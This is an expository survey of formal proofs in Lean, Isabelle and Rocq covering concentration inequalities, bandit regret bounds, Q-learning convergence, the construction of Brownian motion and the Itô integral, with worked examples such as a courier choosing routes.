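The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds deviations after a number of steps fixed in advance. It doesn't apply if someone checks the total after every step and stops when it looks extreme. In a fair game with stakes of 1, the winnings after n tosses exceed 3√n with probability about 0.0014 for any given large n, but almost surely do so for some n.

The solution is to combine the first step of the induction with Ville's inequality. Let Sₙ be the player's winnings after n tosses, with stakes of at most 1. For any s > 0, exp(sSₙ − s²n/2) is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches e^4.5 is at most e^(−4.5). With s = 0.03, this becomes

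P(Sₙ ≥ 150 + 0.015n for some n) ≤ exp(−4.5).

At n = 10,000 the threshold is 300, so this statement implies the earlier bound and also covers every other n with no increase in probability. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* notes that such a guarantee limits false alarms regardless of when or why monitoring stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines the corresponding *confidence sequence* as a sequence of sets that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the unknown quantity at all times.

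Both guarantees, including the one in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), are proved on paper. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published formalization of a time-uniform concentration bound, although the argument above needs little beyond Ville's inequality.

### Markov-dependent data

In the weather chain, the long-run fraction of good days is 2/3, but a good day makes the next one more likely to be good. Successive days are therefore not independent, and the number of good days in the first n days minus 2n/3 is not a martingale, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor Azuma–Hoeffding applies directly. Mathlib's sub-Gaussian file and Karayel and Tan's entry contain no bound for such data, and the survey by Sonoda and colleagues does not list one.

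For a simple chain, one can derive a bound by hand from Azuma–Hoeffding. Let f be 1/3 on a good day and −2/3 on a bad one, so that the sum of f over n days is the number of good days minus 2n/3. Given today's weather, the expected value of f tomorrow is 0.4 times today's value. Let g = f/0.6. Then today's f equals today's g minus the expected value of g tomorrow. The sum of f over n days is therefore the sum of n martingale increments, each the next day's g minus its conditional expectation, plus the difference between the first and last values of g.

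Given the past, each increment lies in an interval of length 5/3, so its parameter is 25/36, and the extra difference is at most 5/3. For 10,000 days, the probability that the number of good days exceeds its long-run value by at least 300 is then at most

exp(−(300 − 5/3)² / (2 × 10,000 × 25/36)) ≈ 0.0017.

If the days were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The same method works for any finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic. In general, g is the sum of the expected values of f today, tomorrow and every later day. This sum converges because the chain approaches its stationary distribution at a geometric rate, which *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* proves in Lean. A numerical bound also requires an explicit value for that rate, which can be much harder to find for a chain with many states than the 0.4 of the weather chain.

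## What has been proved about agents that learn while they act?

A learning agent chooses its own data, because its early results affect what it tries next. Lean and Isabelle have proofs that bound how much an agent loses while it finds out which of several actions is best. Lean also has proofs that two well-known learning algorithms converge, and Rocq has a general convergence theorem for algorithms of this type.

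### Bandits and regret

In a *stochastic multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward from a distribution that depends only on the arm and is unknown to the agent. The *history* is the list of arms picked and rewards received so far, and a *policy* maps each history to a probability distribution over the next arm.

Suppose a courier chooses between two routes every day and scores 1 for arriving on time and −1 for arriving late. Route A is on time with probability 0.8 and Route B with probability 0.75, so their mean scores are 0.6 and 0.5. The *gap* Δₐ of an arm a is the best arm's mean minus its own, which for Route B is 0.1. The *regret* after T pulls is T times the best mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms that the agent pulled. Each pull of arm a adds Δₐ to the regret, so if Nₐ is the number of those pulls,

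E[regret] = Σ Δₐ · E[Nₐ],

where the sum runs over the arms. If the courier takes Route B 500 times, the regret is 500 × 0.1 = 50, whatever the actual scores on those days. To bound the expected regret, it is therefore enough to bound the expected number of times the agent pulls each worse arm. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* notes that regret grows linearly if the share of these pulls does not change over time.

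This can happen to a courier who tries each route once and then always takes the one with the better average. With probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, Route A is late and Route B is on time on their first tries. Route A's average is then −1, and Route B's average can never fall that low, so the courier never takes Route A again. The expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.015 a day.

### The interaction in Lean

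The Lean work on bandits began as a project by Degenne, with a written plan in *LeanBandits* (Degenne, 2025). Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, list regret bounds for two algorithms, explore-then-commit and UCB (upper confidence bound). The code is now part of a broader library, Lean Machine Learning. Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* explains its three main structures:

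- `Algorithm` contains the distribution of the first action and the policy, written as a sequence of Markov kernels.
- `Environment` contains the corresponding kernels for the feedback. For a bandit, they depend only on the latest action.
- `IsAlgEnvSeq` states that a sequence of actions and a sequence of feedback have the conditional distributions that the algorithm and environment specify.

The last structure does not fix a probability space. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives one for every algorithm and environment, and the library includes a proof that any two such pairs of sequences have the same law. A bound on expected regret proved in one construction therefore holds in all of them.

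This freedom is useful because Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed number of independent rewards, but the number of times an agent pulls an arm depends on earlier rewards. Degenne's plan therefore uses a stream of independent rewards for each arm, and each pull gives the agent the next reward in that arm's stream. If the agent stops pulling an arm, fresh random draws complete the stream, which requires a larger probability space.

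### Explore-then-commit

This algorithm pulls each arm m times and then always pulls the one with the best average. If every arm's reward minus its mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, as the courier's scores are, the plan's bound for T ≥ Km is

E[regret] ≤ m · Σ Δₐ + (T − Km) · Σ Δₐ · exp(−mΔₐ²/4).

The first term is the regret from the trial period. The exponential in the second term bounds the probability of committing to arm a, which requires the total reward from m pulls of a to be at least the total from m pulls of the best arm. The first total minus the second has mean −mΔₐ and parameter 2m, so Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−(mΔₐ)²/(4m)).

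Over 100,000 days, the courier's bound is about 7,800 for m = 100, 265 for m = 2,000, and 2,000 for m = 20,000. A good choice of m depends on the gap, which the courier does not know.

### The UCB argument

UCB does not need to know the gap. It pulls each arm once, and then at each time t (counting from 0) it pulls the arm with the highest index, which is

average reward so far + √(2cσ² log(t + 1) / Nₐ).

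Here σ² is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the rewards and c is a constant that the user chooses. The square root is a bonus for arms that the agent has rarely tried. The argument that UCB seldom pulls a worse arm a has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent has pulled an arm exactly m times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average exceeds the true mean by at least the bonus with probability at most exp(−c log(t + 1)) = (t + 1)⁻ᶜ. The same bound holds for an average that is too low.
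2. The actual number of pulls is random, but it lies between 1 and t. Adding up the bounds for all these values gives at most (t + 1)¹⁻ᶜ.
3. The bad event at time t is that the best arm's average is too low by at least its bonus, or that a's average is too high by at least its bonus. Its probability is at most 2(t + 1)¹⁻ᶜ.
4. If UCB pulls a and the bad event has not occurred, the best arm's mean is below its index, which is at most a's index, which is below a's mean plus twice a's bonus. Δₐ is therefore less than twice the bonus, so Nₐ < 8cσ² log(t + 1)/Δₐ².

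Once the agent has pulled a that many times, it can pull a again only when the bad event occurs. Multiplying the expected number of pulls by Δₐ gives the regret. The Lean theorem, for any c > 0, any σ² > 0 and any number of pulls n, is

E[regret] ≤ Σ [ 8cσ² log(n + 1)/Δₐ + Δₐ · (2 + 2S(c, n)) ].

S(c, n), named `constSum` in Lean, depends only on c and n. It corresponds to the sum of (t + 1)¹⁻ᶜ over t < n in the argument above. For c = 3, that sum never exceeds 1.65. For c = 1, it equals n, and the bound is useless because regret never exceeds n times the largest gap. The formula includes the best arm, whose gap is 0, but Lean defines division by 0 to give 0, so its term is 0.

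With c = 3, the courier's regret bound is about 2,764 over 100,000 days and 3,869 over ten million, while always taking Route B would give a regret of 10,000 and 1,000,000. Explore-then-commit has a smaller bound over 100,000 days if m = 2,000, but choosing that m requires a good guess at the gap.

### Lower bounds and other bandit proofs

A lower bound would show how much of this regret is unavoidable. *bandit theory part i* (2016) describes the classical one, which Lai and Robbins proved on paper in 1985. It covers strategies whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n on every bandit with two-valued rewards. For the courier, the regret of any such strategy must eventually grow at least as fast as about 13.5 log n, while the main term of the UCB bound is 240 log n. As of April 2026, Lean Machine Learning listed the bounds for explore-then-commit and UCB but no lower bound.

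Isabelle also has a UCB development. Faber's *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) proves regret bounds for a finite set of arms. It uses a locale that fixes the arms, their means and one optimal arm.

In a *linear* bandit, the mean reward is a linear function of d known features, so an agent can learn about one action by trying another. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a Lean proof that the regret of OFUL, a version of UCB for this setting, grows at most in proportion to d√(T log T). The code contains no `sorry`, but it assumes 12 standard results about matrices as axioms, so Lean checks neither their proofs nor whether the code states them correctly.

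The UCB theorem also concerns an algorithm that a computer cannot run, because it calculates with exact real numbers. Degenne plans to generate a floating-point version automatically from the Lean definition. The theorem would not apply directly to that version, but the translation would be the only difference between it and the algorithm in the theorem.

### Learning from noisy updates

In a bandit, today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's options. In a Markov decision process it does, so an agent must also learn where its actions lead. *Q-learning* does this without estimating the transition probabilities. It keeps a number q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it makes the update

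q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + λ · max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ],

where α is the step size and λ is the discount factor. For the machine described earlier, λ is ½ and a repair costs 0.2. Suppose the estimate for paying on a broken day is 0, the owner pays, and the machine works the next day, when the best estimate is 1. The target is −0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.3, so with α = ½ the estimate rises to 0.15. The correct value is 0.56.

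Each target is random, so the estimates can settle only if the step sizes shrink. The usual *Robbins–Monro conditions* require positive step sizes αₙ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. If the sum of the step sizes were finite, the estimate might stop before it reached the right value. The finite sum of squares limits the total variance of the noise. With αₙ = 1/(n + 1), the rule x ← x + αₙ(y − x) computes the ordinary average of the observations y.

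*Stochastic approximation* is the general theory of such updates. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, prove a theorem of Dvoretzky in Rocq for real-valued estimates of the form Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Wₙ. Here Tₙ depends on the history and Wₙ is noise. The theorem has two main hypotheses:

- The noise has conditional expectation 0 given the past, and the sum of E[Wₙ²] is finite.
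- For a target x* and non-negative numbers αₙ, βₙ and γₙ, |Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|Xₙ − x*| − γₙ). The αₙ tend to 0, the βₙ have a finite sum, and the γₙ have an infinite sum.

The estimate Xₙ then converges to x* almost surely. Without noise, each step would bring the estimate closer to x* by γₙ, apart from a small expansion βₙ, until it is within αₙ of x*. The proof enlarges the αₙ if necessary to make the sum of E[Wₙ²]/αₙ² finite, while keeping their limit at 0. By Chebyshev's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the noise Wₙ then almost surely exceeds αₙ in size only finitely often. A separate theorem shows that the accumulated noise converges, and the rest of the proof concerns ordinary sequences of numbers.

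Vajjha and colleagues chose this theorem partly because it implies the convergence of Q-learning, but they did not formalize that application. Zhang argues that doing so would take substantial further work for the form of Q-learning people use today. Older versions used a separate step-size schedule for each state-action pair, based on its number of visits. The modern form uses one schedule for all pairs, so a proof must show that the step sizes applied to each pair almost surely sum to infinity.

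### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Zhang instead uses a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let zₙ be a non-negative, integrable process adapted to a filtration ℱ, let the numbers Tₙ satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and let C ≥ 0. If

E[zₙ₊₁ | ℱₙ] ≤ (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + C·Tₙ²,

then zₙ converges to 0 almost surely. The process is almost a supermartingale, since only the term C·Tₙ² can make it rise on average.

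One proof adds all the future rises, C(Tₙ² + Tₙ₊₁² + …), to the present value zₙ. The resulting process is a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges almost surely. The added part tends to 0, so zₙ converges too. The expected falls Tₙ · E[zₙ] have a finite sum, but the Tₙ have an infinite sum, so E[zₙ] must come arbitrarily close to 0. By Fatou's lemma, the limit of zₙ is therefore 0.

Zhang applies the theorem by taking zₙ to be a measure of the squared error in the estimates. For Q-learning, the Bellman equation gives a contraction in the largest error over all states and actions, but this maximum is not a smooth function. Zhang therefore uses the p-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is smooth and close to the largest error when p is large.

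If the samples are independent, the noise has conditional expectation 0 and the theorem applies directly. An agent that follows one path gets dependent samples, so the proof divides time into blocks long enough for the chain to approach its stationary distribution. The change over a block is then the sum of the expected update, noise with conditional expectation 0, and a remainder proportional to the square of the block's total step size.

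The block argument restricts the step sizes to 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between ⅔ and 1, excluding both ends. For independent samples, the Lean proof allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The Q-learning theorem for a single path also assumes:

- finitely many states and actions
- a fixed policy for choosing actions
- an irreducible and aperiodic chain of state–action pairs under that policy.

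The estimates then almost surely converge to the optimal values.

Zhang proves a similar theorem for *linear temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. The weights converge, but the estimated values can be wrong if the features are too crude. Suppose the owner never pays for repairs and the only feature is the constant 1, so both states must get the same value. The estimate then converges to 4/3, although the working state is worth 1.75 and the broken state 0.5.

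About 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, prove that the conditional expectation of a function of a later state equals the function's average under the transition matrix. As of November 2025, Zhang had not formalized convergence rates or algorithms that change the policy as they learn, such as policy-gradient methods. He expects such algorithms to require major changes to the framework.

### Harm during learning

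A regret bound limits expected loss but can still allow many harmful actions. Suppose the delivery robot uses UCB to choose between the safe main road and the shortcut, where it crashes with probability ½. If it scores 1 for a safe trip and 0 for a crash, its expected regret equals its expected number of crashes. With c = 3 and σ² = ¼, the Lean bound for 10,000 days is about 113 crashes, far fewer than the 5,000 expected if the robot always took the shortcut. But even one crash may be unacceptable, and UCB takes each road once in the first two days, so the robot has a ½ chance of crashing in that time.

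Making the penalty for a crash 1,000 times larger doesn't help. The theorem requires σ² to reflect the larger range of rewards, so the bonus also grows by a factor of 1,000 and UCB makes the same choices. UCB also keeps trying the shortcut forever, because the bonus of an arm that it stopped pulling would grow without limit. If the robot can always continue after a crash, it almost surely crashes infinitely often, by Lévy's lemma.

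The Q-learning theorem is about the agent's estimates, not its behaviour. The policy that gathers the data stays fixed, so it is no safer after a million steps than at the start. The theorem has no convergence rate, so it also doesn't bound how long it would take to get a good policy from the estimates. Irreducibility means that the agent almost surely tries every action, including the harmful ones, in every state infinitely often. It also excludes systems that can fail permanently, since the chain could not leave the failed state. A developer can remove dangerous actions from the model before learning starts, but only if someone already knows which ones they are.

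## How was Brownian motion constructed in Lean?

Unlike the learning algorithms described above, Brownian motion runs in continuous time. Degenne, Pfaffelhuber and a group of volunteers finished constructing it in Lean in July 2025. They first constructed a law with the right joint distribution at every finite set of times, then modified the resulting process to make its paths continuous.

### The definition

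Degenne and colleagues call a real-valued process X, with a value for every time t ≥ 0, a *Brownian motion* if it meets two conditions:

1. Its paths are almost surely continuous.
2. For any times t₁, …, tₙ, the values of X at those times have a joint Gaussian law with mean 0, and the covariance of Xₛ and Xₜ is the smaller of s and t.

The variance of Xₜ is therefore t, so X₀ is almost surely 0. For s ≤ t, the change Xₜ − Xₛ has variance t − 2s + s = t − s.

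In Lean, `IsBrownian X P` states that the process X is a Brownian motion under the measure P. Theorems about this predicate apply to any Brownian motion on any probability space, but they would be vacuous if no process satisfied it. Most of the project's work went into constructing a process that does.

### Gaussian laws at finitely many times

When the project began, Mathlib had only one-dimensional normal distributions. The group defined a probability measure on a Banach space as Gaussian if every continuous linear function of the outcome has a one-dimensional normal distribution, where a constant counts as normal with variance 0. This definition does not require the measure to have a density. For example, the pair (X₀, X₁) has no density in the plane because its first coordinate is always 0.

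Most of the calculations use the *characteristic function*, which sends a vector u to E[e^(i⟨u, X⟩)] and determines the law of X uniquely. X is Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix C exactly when

E[e^(i⟨u, X⟩)] = exp(i⟨u, m⟩ − uᵀCu/2) for every u.

If Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = C, then AZ is a Gaussian vector with mean 0 and covariance C. For example, the values of Brownian motion at times 1 and 4 must have variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1, and the pair (Z₁, Z₁ + √3·Z₂) meets these requirements.

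Such a matrix A exists only if C is *positive semidefinite*, meaning uᵀCu ≥ 0 for every u. This number is the variance of ⟨u, X⟩, so it cannot be negative. According to Mathlib's *Multivariate Gaussian distributions*, the Lean definition accepts any matrix C, but if C is not positive semidefinite, it gives the measure that puts all its probability on the mean. Without a proof that C is positive semidefinite, the process defined as Brownian motion might therefore be constant.

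The proof uses the functions that are 1 on the interval from 0 to tᵢ and 0 elsewhere. The integral of the product of two of them is the smaller of tᵢ and tⱼ, so uᵀCu is the integral of the square of the weighted sum of all the functions, with weights uᵢ. It is never negative because it is the integral of a square. For times 1 and 4 and u = (a, b), the weighted sum is a + b up to time 1 and b from then until time 4, so uᵀCu = (a + b)² + 3b².

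These laws are consistent, as the Kolmogorov extension theorem requires, because a linear image of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian and removing a time leaves the other covariances unchanged. The theorem then gives a law on the set of all functions of time. A process with this law, which the group calls *pre-Brownian*, may have discontinuous paths.

### The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem

A path f is *Hölder continuous* with exponent γ > 0 if, for some constant L, |f(t) − f(s)| ≤ L·|t − s|^γ for all s and t. Such a path is continuous, and a larger γ is a stronger condition over short times.

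For a process X with times from 0 to 1 and values in a complete metric space with distance d, the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem assumes that, for some p > 0, q > 1 and M ≥ 0,

E[d(Xₛ, Xₜ)ᵖ] ≤ M·|t − s|^q for all s and t.

X then has a modification whose paths are Hölder continuous with every positive exponent γ < (q − 1)/p. The usual proof works with the dyadic times k/2ⁿ:

1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that X changes by at least 2^(−γn) between two given neighbouring times k/2ⁿ and (k + 1)/2ⁿ is at most M·2^(−n(q − γp)).
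2. There are 2ⁿ such pairs, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most M·2^(−n(q − 1 − γp)). These bounds have a finite sum over n because γ < (q − 1)/p.
3. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely all changes between neighbours are below 2^(−γn) once n is large enough.
4. Two dyadic times at most 2⁻ⁿ apart can be joined by steps of lengths 2⁻ⁿ, 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ and so on, with at most two steps of each length. For large n, the changes along these steps add up to at most a constant times 2^(−γn), so X is Hölder continuous on the dyadic times.
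5. Let Yₜ be the limit of X along dyadic times that approach t. By the moment condition, X at those times also converges to Xₜ in probability, so Yₜ = Xₜ almost surely.

For Brownian motion, Xₜ − Xₛ is normal with variance h = |t − s|, which gives all its moments:

| Moment | Value | Hölder exponents |
|---|---:|---|
| Second | h | None |
| Fourth | 3h² | Below 1/4 |
| Sixth | 15h³ | Below 1/3 |
| Twentieth | 654,729,075h¹⁰ | Below 0.45 |

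The second moment gives q = 1, which is too small. No argument could prove continuity from the second moment alone. If customers arrive at random at an average rate of one per hour, the number of arrivals by time t, minus t, has the same second moments as Brownian motion, but it jumps at every arrival.

In general, the moment of order 2n is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1) × hⁿ, so p = 2n and q = n. The limit on the exponent is then (n − 1)/(2n) = ½ − 1/(2n), which approaches ½ as n grows. For every exponent below ½, some moment is therefore high enough.

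### More general sets of times

Dyadic times exist only on the real line, but the Lean proof follows a 2023 theorem of Krätschmer and Urusov that allows more general index sets. The index set T can be any metric space that, for every ε up to its diameter, can be covered by at most c·ε⁻ᵈ balls of radius ε. An interval has d = 1 and a square has d = 2, so the theorem also applies to random surfaces. The theorem requires q > d and gives Hölder exponents below (q − d)/p.

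The centres of the balls replace the dyadic times. On a line, each grid point has only two neighbours, but in a general space the number of pairs of nearby centres could be close to the square of the number of centres. Adding the bounds for all these pairs would replace q − d with q − 2d. For Brownian motion, the fourth moment would then give an exponent of 0 instead of ¼.

A *pair reduction lemma* avoids this loss. It selects a number of pairs proportional to the number of centres, so that the largest change over all nearby pairs is at most twice the largest change over the selected ones. The points in a selected pair can be farther apart, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of centres, but this does not affect the range of exponents.

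The Lean version is slightly more general than the 2023 theorem because it allows distinct points to be at distance 0. It also fills a small gap in the published proof, which used Minkowski's inequality and so covered only p ≥ 1, although the theorem is true for all p > 0.

No finite number of balls of a given size can cover all times t ≥ 0. The group therefore applied the theorem to the times below n, for each n, and combined the resulting modifications. They also combined the modifications for different exponents. Both steps work because two continuous modifications of the same process almost surely agree at every rational time, and so at every time.

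This last step was harder in Lean than on paper, because the set of outcomes on which two modifications agree has to be an event. In October 2025, Degenne told the Lean community that the proof still needed the state space to be separable (to have a countable dense subset), an assumption that Krätschmer and Urusov did not make. The December version removes this assumption by recording that the proof constructs each modification as a limit of X on one event and a fixed value elsewhere.

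The final process, `brownian`, has a continuous path for every outcome, not just almost surely. In *Formalization of Brownian motion*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues also give the Lean statement that every path is Hölder continuous near every time, for every exponent below ½.

### Wiener measure

Because the paths are continuous, the process has a law, called *Wiener measure*, on the space of continuous functions. This space has the topology of uniform convergence on bounded time intervals, and its events are those generated by the open sets. The group proved that the values at individual times generate the same events.

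In this space, properties that depend on uncountably many times can be events. One example is never exceeding 100 between times 0 and 1.

Lean has one type for continuous functions and another for functions paired with a proof of continuity. *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* therefore includes a translation between the two types, which would not appear in a pen-and-paper proof.

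### Properties of Brownian motion

Several properties follow from the covariance formula. For example, if B is a Brownian motion and c > 0, the covariance of B_cs and B_ct, divided by c, is the smaller of s and t. So the process with value B_ct/√c at time t is also a Brownian motion.

The proof of the *weak Markov property* starts from a fixed time r. For s ≤ r, the covariance of Bₛ with the later change Bᵣ₊ₜ − Bᵣ is s − s = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with covariance 0 are independent, so the change after time r is independent of the path up to r. The variables must be jointly Gaussian for this to follow. For example, if Z is standard Gaussian and a fair coin decides the sign of Z′ = ±Z, then both are Gaussian with covariance 0, but they are dependent because |Z| = |Z′|.

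The process t·B₁/ₜ, with value 0 at time 0, also has the right covariances. Its continuity at 0 is not obvious, because times near 0 correspond to very late times of B. The proof takes a continuous modification, which almost surely agrees with the process at all positive times, so the two have the same limit at 0. It follows that Bₜ/t almost surely tends to 0 as t grows.

The group also proved that a continuous process with independent increments is a Brownian motion if its value at each time t is normal with mean 0 and variance t. It also proved *Blumenthal's zero–one law*, by which an event has probability 0 or 1 if an observer can decide it from any initial stretch of the path, however short. One such event is that the path is positive at some time in every interval just after 0. The path is positive at any given time after 0 with probability ½, so this event has probability at least ½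 and therefore, by the law, probability 1.

In December 2025, Degenne and colleagues left these results for later:

- Almost every path is differentiable nowhere.
- B has the strong Markov property at almost surely finite stopping times.
- B is a martingale, and B is the only continuous process starting at 0 for which both the process and its square minus t are martingales (Lévy's characterisation).

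Coelho proved in June 2026 that the Itô integral is a continuous martingale. Since the Itô integral of the constant 1 is B, this gives the martingale property of B on bounded time intervals. A June 2026 copy of the project's overview includes none of the other results on the list, but it also omits Blumenthal's law, so a proof of one of them may exist.

The strong Markov property would be the most useful of these for safety proofs. After the path first reaches 2, it is equally likely to be above or below 2 at a fixed later time. The probability of reaching 2 by time 1 is therefore twice the probability that B₁ ≥ 2, or about 0.046. This argument restarts the path at a random time, so the weak Markov property does not justify it.

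### The Isabelle version

Pardillo Laursen and Foster proved the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem in Isabelle. Their Archive of Formal Proofs entry, *Kolmogorov Chentsov*, uses the dyadic argument with times t ≥ 0. The proof also required theories of Hölder continuity, convergence in measure and dyadic intervals. This version is general enough for Brownian motion but does not cover random surfaces.

According to its own description, the entry is preparation for a construction of Brownian motion. Laursen, Foster and Post described such a construction in a 2024 preprint, but in December 2025 Degenne and colleagues thought its public code was still unfinished. The first finished construction appears to have been in Lean.

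### The blueprint

Degenne (2025), in *Second phase of the project*, recalled that he and Pfaffelhuber had planned a private project two years earlier but made little progress. Before opening the project to others, Degenne spent three weeks, part-time, writing a *blueprint* of about 40 pages. A blueprint is a website that divides a long proof into small lemmas and shows in a coloured graph how they depend on each other and which are ready to prove. Degenne also wrote the Lean definitions and many of the theorem statements, often by pasting in the text of a lemma and correcting the statement that GitHub Copilot suggested.

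Volunteers then claimed lemmas by number in a chat channel. They finished in another three weeks, although at the end of August 2025 the repository still had a `sorry` in place of the proof that Gaussian variables have finite moments. Degenne had already proved this in a separate contribution to Mathlib and was splitting that contribution into smaller pieces for review (Degenne 2025, *Mathlib PRs*).

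The Lean work exposed a small gap in the blueprint's proof, separate from the omission in the 2023 paper, and the group filled it with a new lemma. They also had to correct the blueprint's constants several times. They could do this safely because Lean reports an error wherever a changed constant breaks a later calculation. The written text can still contain slips that do not affect the Lean proof. For example, one version gives the limit of (n + 1)/(2n + 4) as 2 instead of ½.

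### The move into Mathlib

Degenne wants everything in the project to move into Mathlib eventually. He advised contributors to submit lemmas about existing Mathlib definitions right away, but to try out new definitions before submitting them. Some contributions also had to wait for others. The definitions of covers, which the continuity theorem needs, were on hold from July to November 2025 because someone else had already submitted similar ones.

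By June 2026, Mathlib contained multivariate Gaussian laws, a proof that they remain consistent when a coordinate is removed, and a definition of Gaussian processes. Mathlib's *Independence of Gaussian processes* contained the theorem behind the weak Markov property. *Stochastic processes satisfying the Kolmogorov condition* defined the moment condition, but that does not imply that Mathlib had the continuity theorem.

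The construction itself had probably not moved into Mathlib by July 2026, when the finance package *MathFin* still imported the Brownian motion repository separately. The repository had also become the base for a second phase, on stochastic integrals, which Degenne (2026) described as ongoing in a June talk.

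## Are stochastic integrals and differential equations formalized?

A differential equation describes a system by how fast it changes. If noise acts on the system at every moment, the equation needs an integral against Brownian motion, which ordinary calculus does not provide. In June 2026, Coelho constructed this integral, the Itô integral, in Lean. By November 2026, Coelho's finance library also had theorems about differential equations. Degenne's group is working on a more general integral for Mathlib.

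### Why ordinary integration fails

Suppose the price of an asset follows a Brownian motion B, and a trader holds φₛ shares at time s. If the holding changes only finitely many times, the profit is the sum of each holding times the price change while it is held. If the holding changes continuously, one would like to define the profit as the limit of such sums over finer and finer time steps.

In ordinary calculus these sums converge if the price path has finite *variation*, the total distance it travels up and down. A Brownian path almost surely has infinite variation. Between times 0 and 1, its expected total movement is about 25 when measured over 1,000 equal steps and about 798 over a million.

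The squares of the changes behave better. Divide the time from 0 to t into n steps of length t/n. The square of each change has mean t/n and variance 3(t/n)² − (t/n)² = 2(t/n)², where the 3 comes from the fourth moment of a Gaussian. Because the changes are independent,

E[(sum of squared changes − t)²] = n · 2(t/n)² = 2t²/n.

For t = 1 and n = 1,000, the variance is 0.002, so the sum typically differs from 1 by about 0.045. The sum's limit, t, is the *quadratic variation* of B. A continuous path with finite variation would have quadratic variation 0, because the sum of squares is at most the largest change times the total movement.

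If the trader's holding equals the current price, one can multiply each price change by the price at the start or the end of the step. The two sums differ by the sum of the squared changes, which tends to t rather than 0. Itô's integral uses the price at the start, since a trader has to choose a holding before seeing the next change. UCLA's *MATH 275D notes* explain that the construction relies on an isometry, a map that preserves distances, rather than on convergence for each path.

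### Building the integral

Coelho fixes an end time T and constructs the integral in four steps:

1. *Simple processes.* Let φ equal ξₖ between times tₖ and tₖ₊₁, where ξₖ is bounded and known at time tₖ. Its integral is the sum of the terms ξₖ · (B at tₖ₊₁ − B at tₖ).
2. *Isometry.* The expected square of this integral equals E[∫ φₛ² ds], with the inner integral running from 0 to T.
3. *Density.* Simple processes come arbitrarily close to every predictable process φ for which E[∫ φₛ² ds] is finite.
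4. *Extension.* If simple processes φₙ converge to φ, the isometry keeps their integrals equally close to each other, so the integrals converge in L². The limit is the Itô integral ∫ φ dB.

To illustrate the isometry, suppose the trader holds one share until time 1 and then, until time 2, two shares if B₁ > 0 and none otherwise. The expected squared profit is 1 from the first period plus ½ × 4 = 2 from the second. The cross term is 0 because the second price change has mean 0 and is independent of everything known at time 1. The expected integral of the squared holding is also 1 + 2 = 3.

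The hardest step was proving that simple processes are dense. If they were not, some non-zero process would be orthogonal to all of them, so it is enough to show that any process ψ orthogonal to every simple process is 0 almost everywhere. For an event F known at time a, the process that equals 1 between times a and b if F has occurred, and 0 otherwise, is simple. The integral of ψ over the corresponding set of times and outcomes is therefore 0. These sets are closed under intersection and generate all predictable sets, so by Dynkin's theorem ψ integrates to 0 over every predictable set, which means ψ is 0 almost everywhere.

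Coelho defines the space of integrands with a measure restricted to the predictable sigma-algebra. A limit of predictable processes in this space is therefore predictable, and this doesn't have to be proved separately in every later convergence argument.

The integral up to an earlier time t is the conditional expectation of the whole integral given what is known at t. The two are equal for simple processes and depend continuously on φ, so they are equal for every φ. The integral is therefore a martingale by the tower property.

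The construction so far defines the integral only almost surely at each time, which doesn't establish that its paths are continuous. Coelho uses a maximal inequality from the Brownian motion repository to show that, on almost every path, suitable simple approximations converge uniformly over the interval, so their limit is continuous. The filtration has to include all events of probability 0, because the proof changes the process on such an event, which might not otherwise be observable by time t. UCLA makes the same assumption.

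### The integral of B dB

For any numbers a and b, a(b − a) = ½(b² − a² − (b − a)²). Applying this to each step and adding the results gives

sum of (B at the start × change in B) = ½(B_T² − B₀² − sum of squared changes).

The last sum tends to T. Therefore

∫ B dB = ½(B_T² − B₀² − T).

Ordinary calculus would give the same formula without −T/2. That term makes the expectation 0, as it must be for a martingale that starts at 0. For T = 1 and 1,000 steps, the mean squared error of the sum is 0.0005, a quarter of the error in the quadratic variation.

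Coelho's Lean theorem applies to an integrand constructed as a limit of truncated step versions of B. According to *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, the formal statement does not identify that integrand as B. A version that names the integrand follows from a more general theorem in the library, but Coelho has not stated it separately.

### Itô's formula

Itô's formula is the chain rule for this calculus:

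f(B_T) − f(B₀) = ∫ f′(B) dB + ½ ∫ f″(Bₛ) ds.

Coelho's proof divides the time up to T into n equal steps and applies a second-order Taylor expansion to each. Adding the expansions gives three sums:

- The first-order terms are f′(B) at the start of each step times the change in B. They converge to the Itô integral by the isometry.
- The second-order terms are ½f″(B) times the squared change. Replacing each squared change with T/n produces a mean squared error proportional to 1/n, by the same argument as for the quadratic variation. What remains is an ordinary Riemann sum for ½ ∫ f″(Bₛ) ds.
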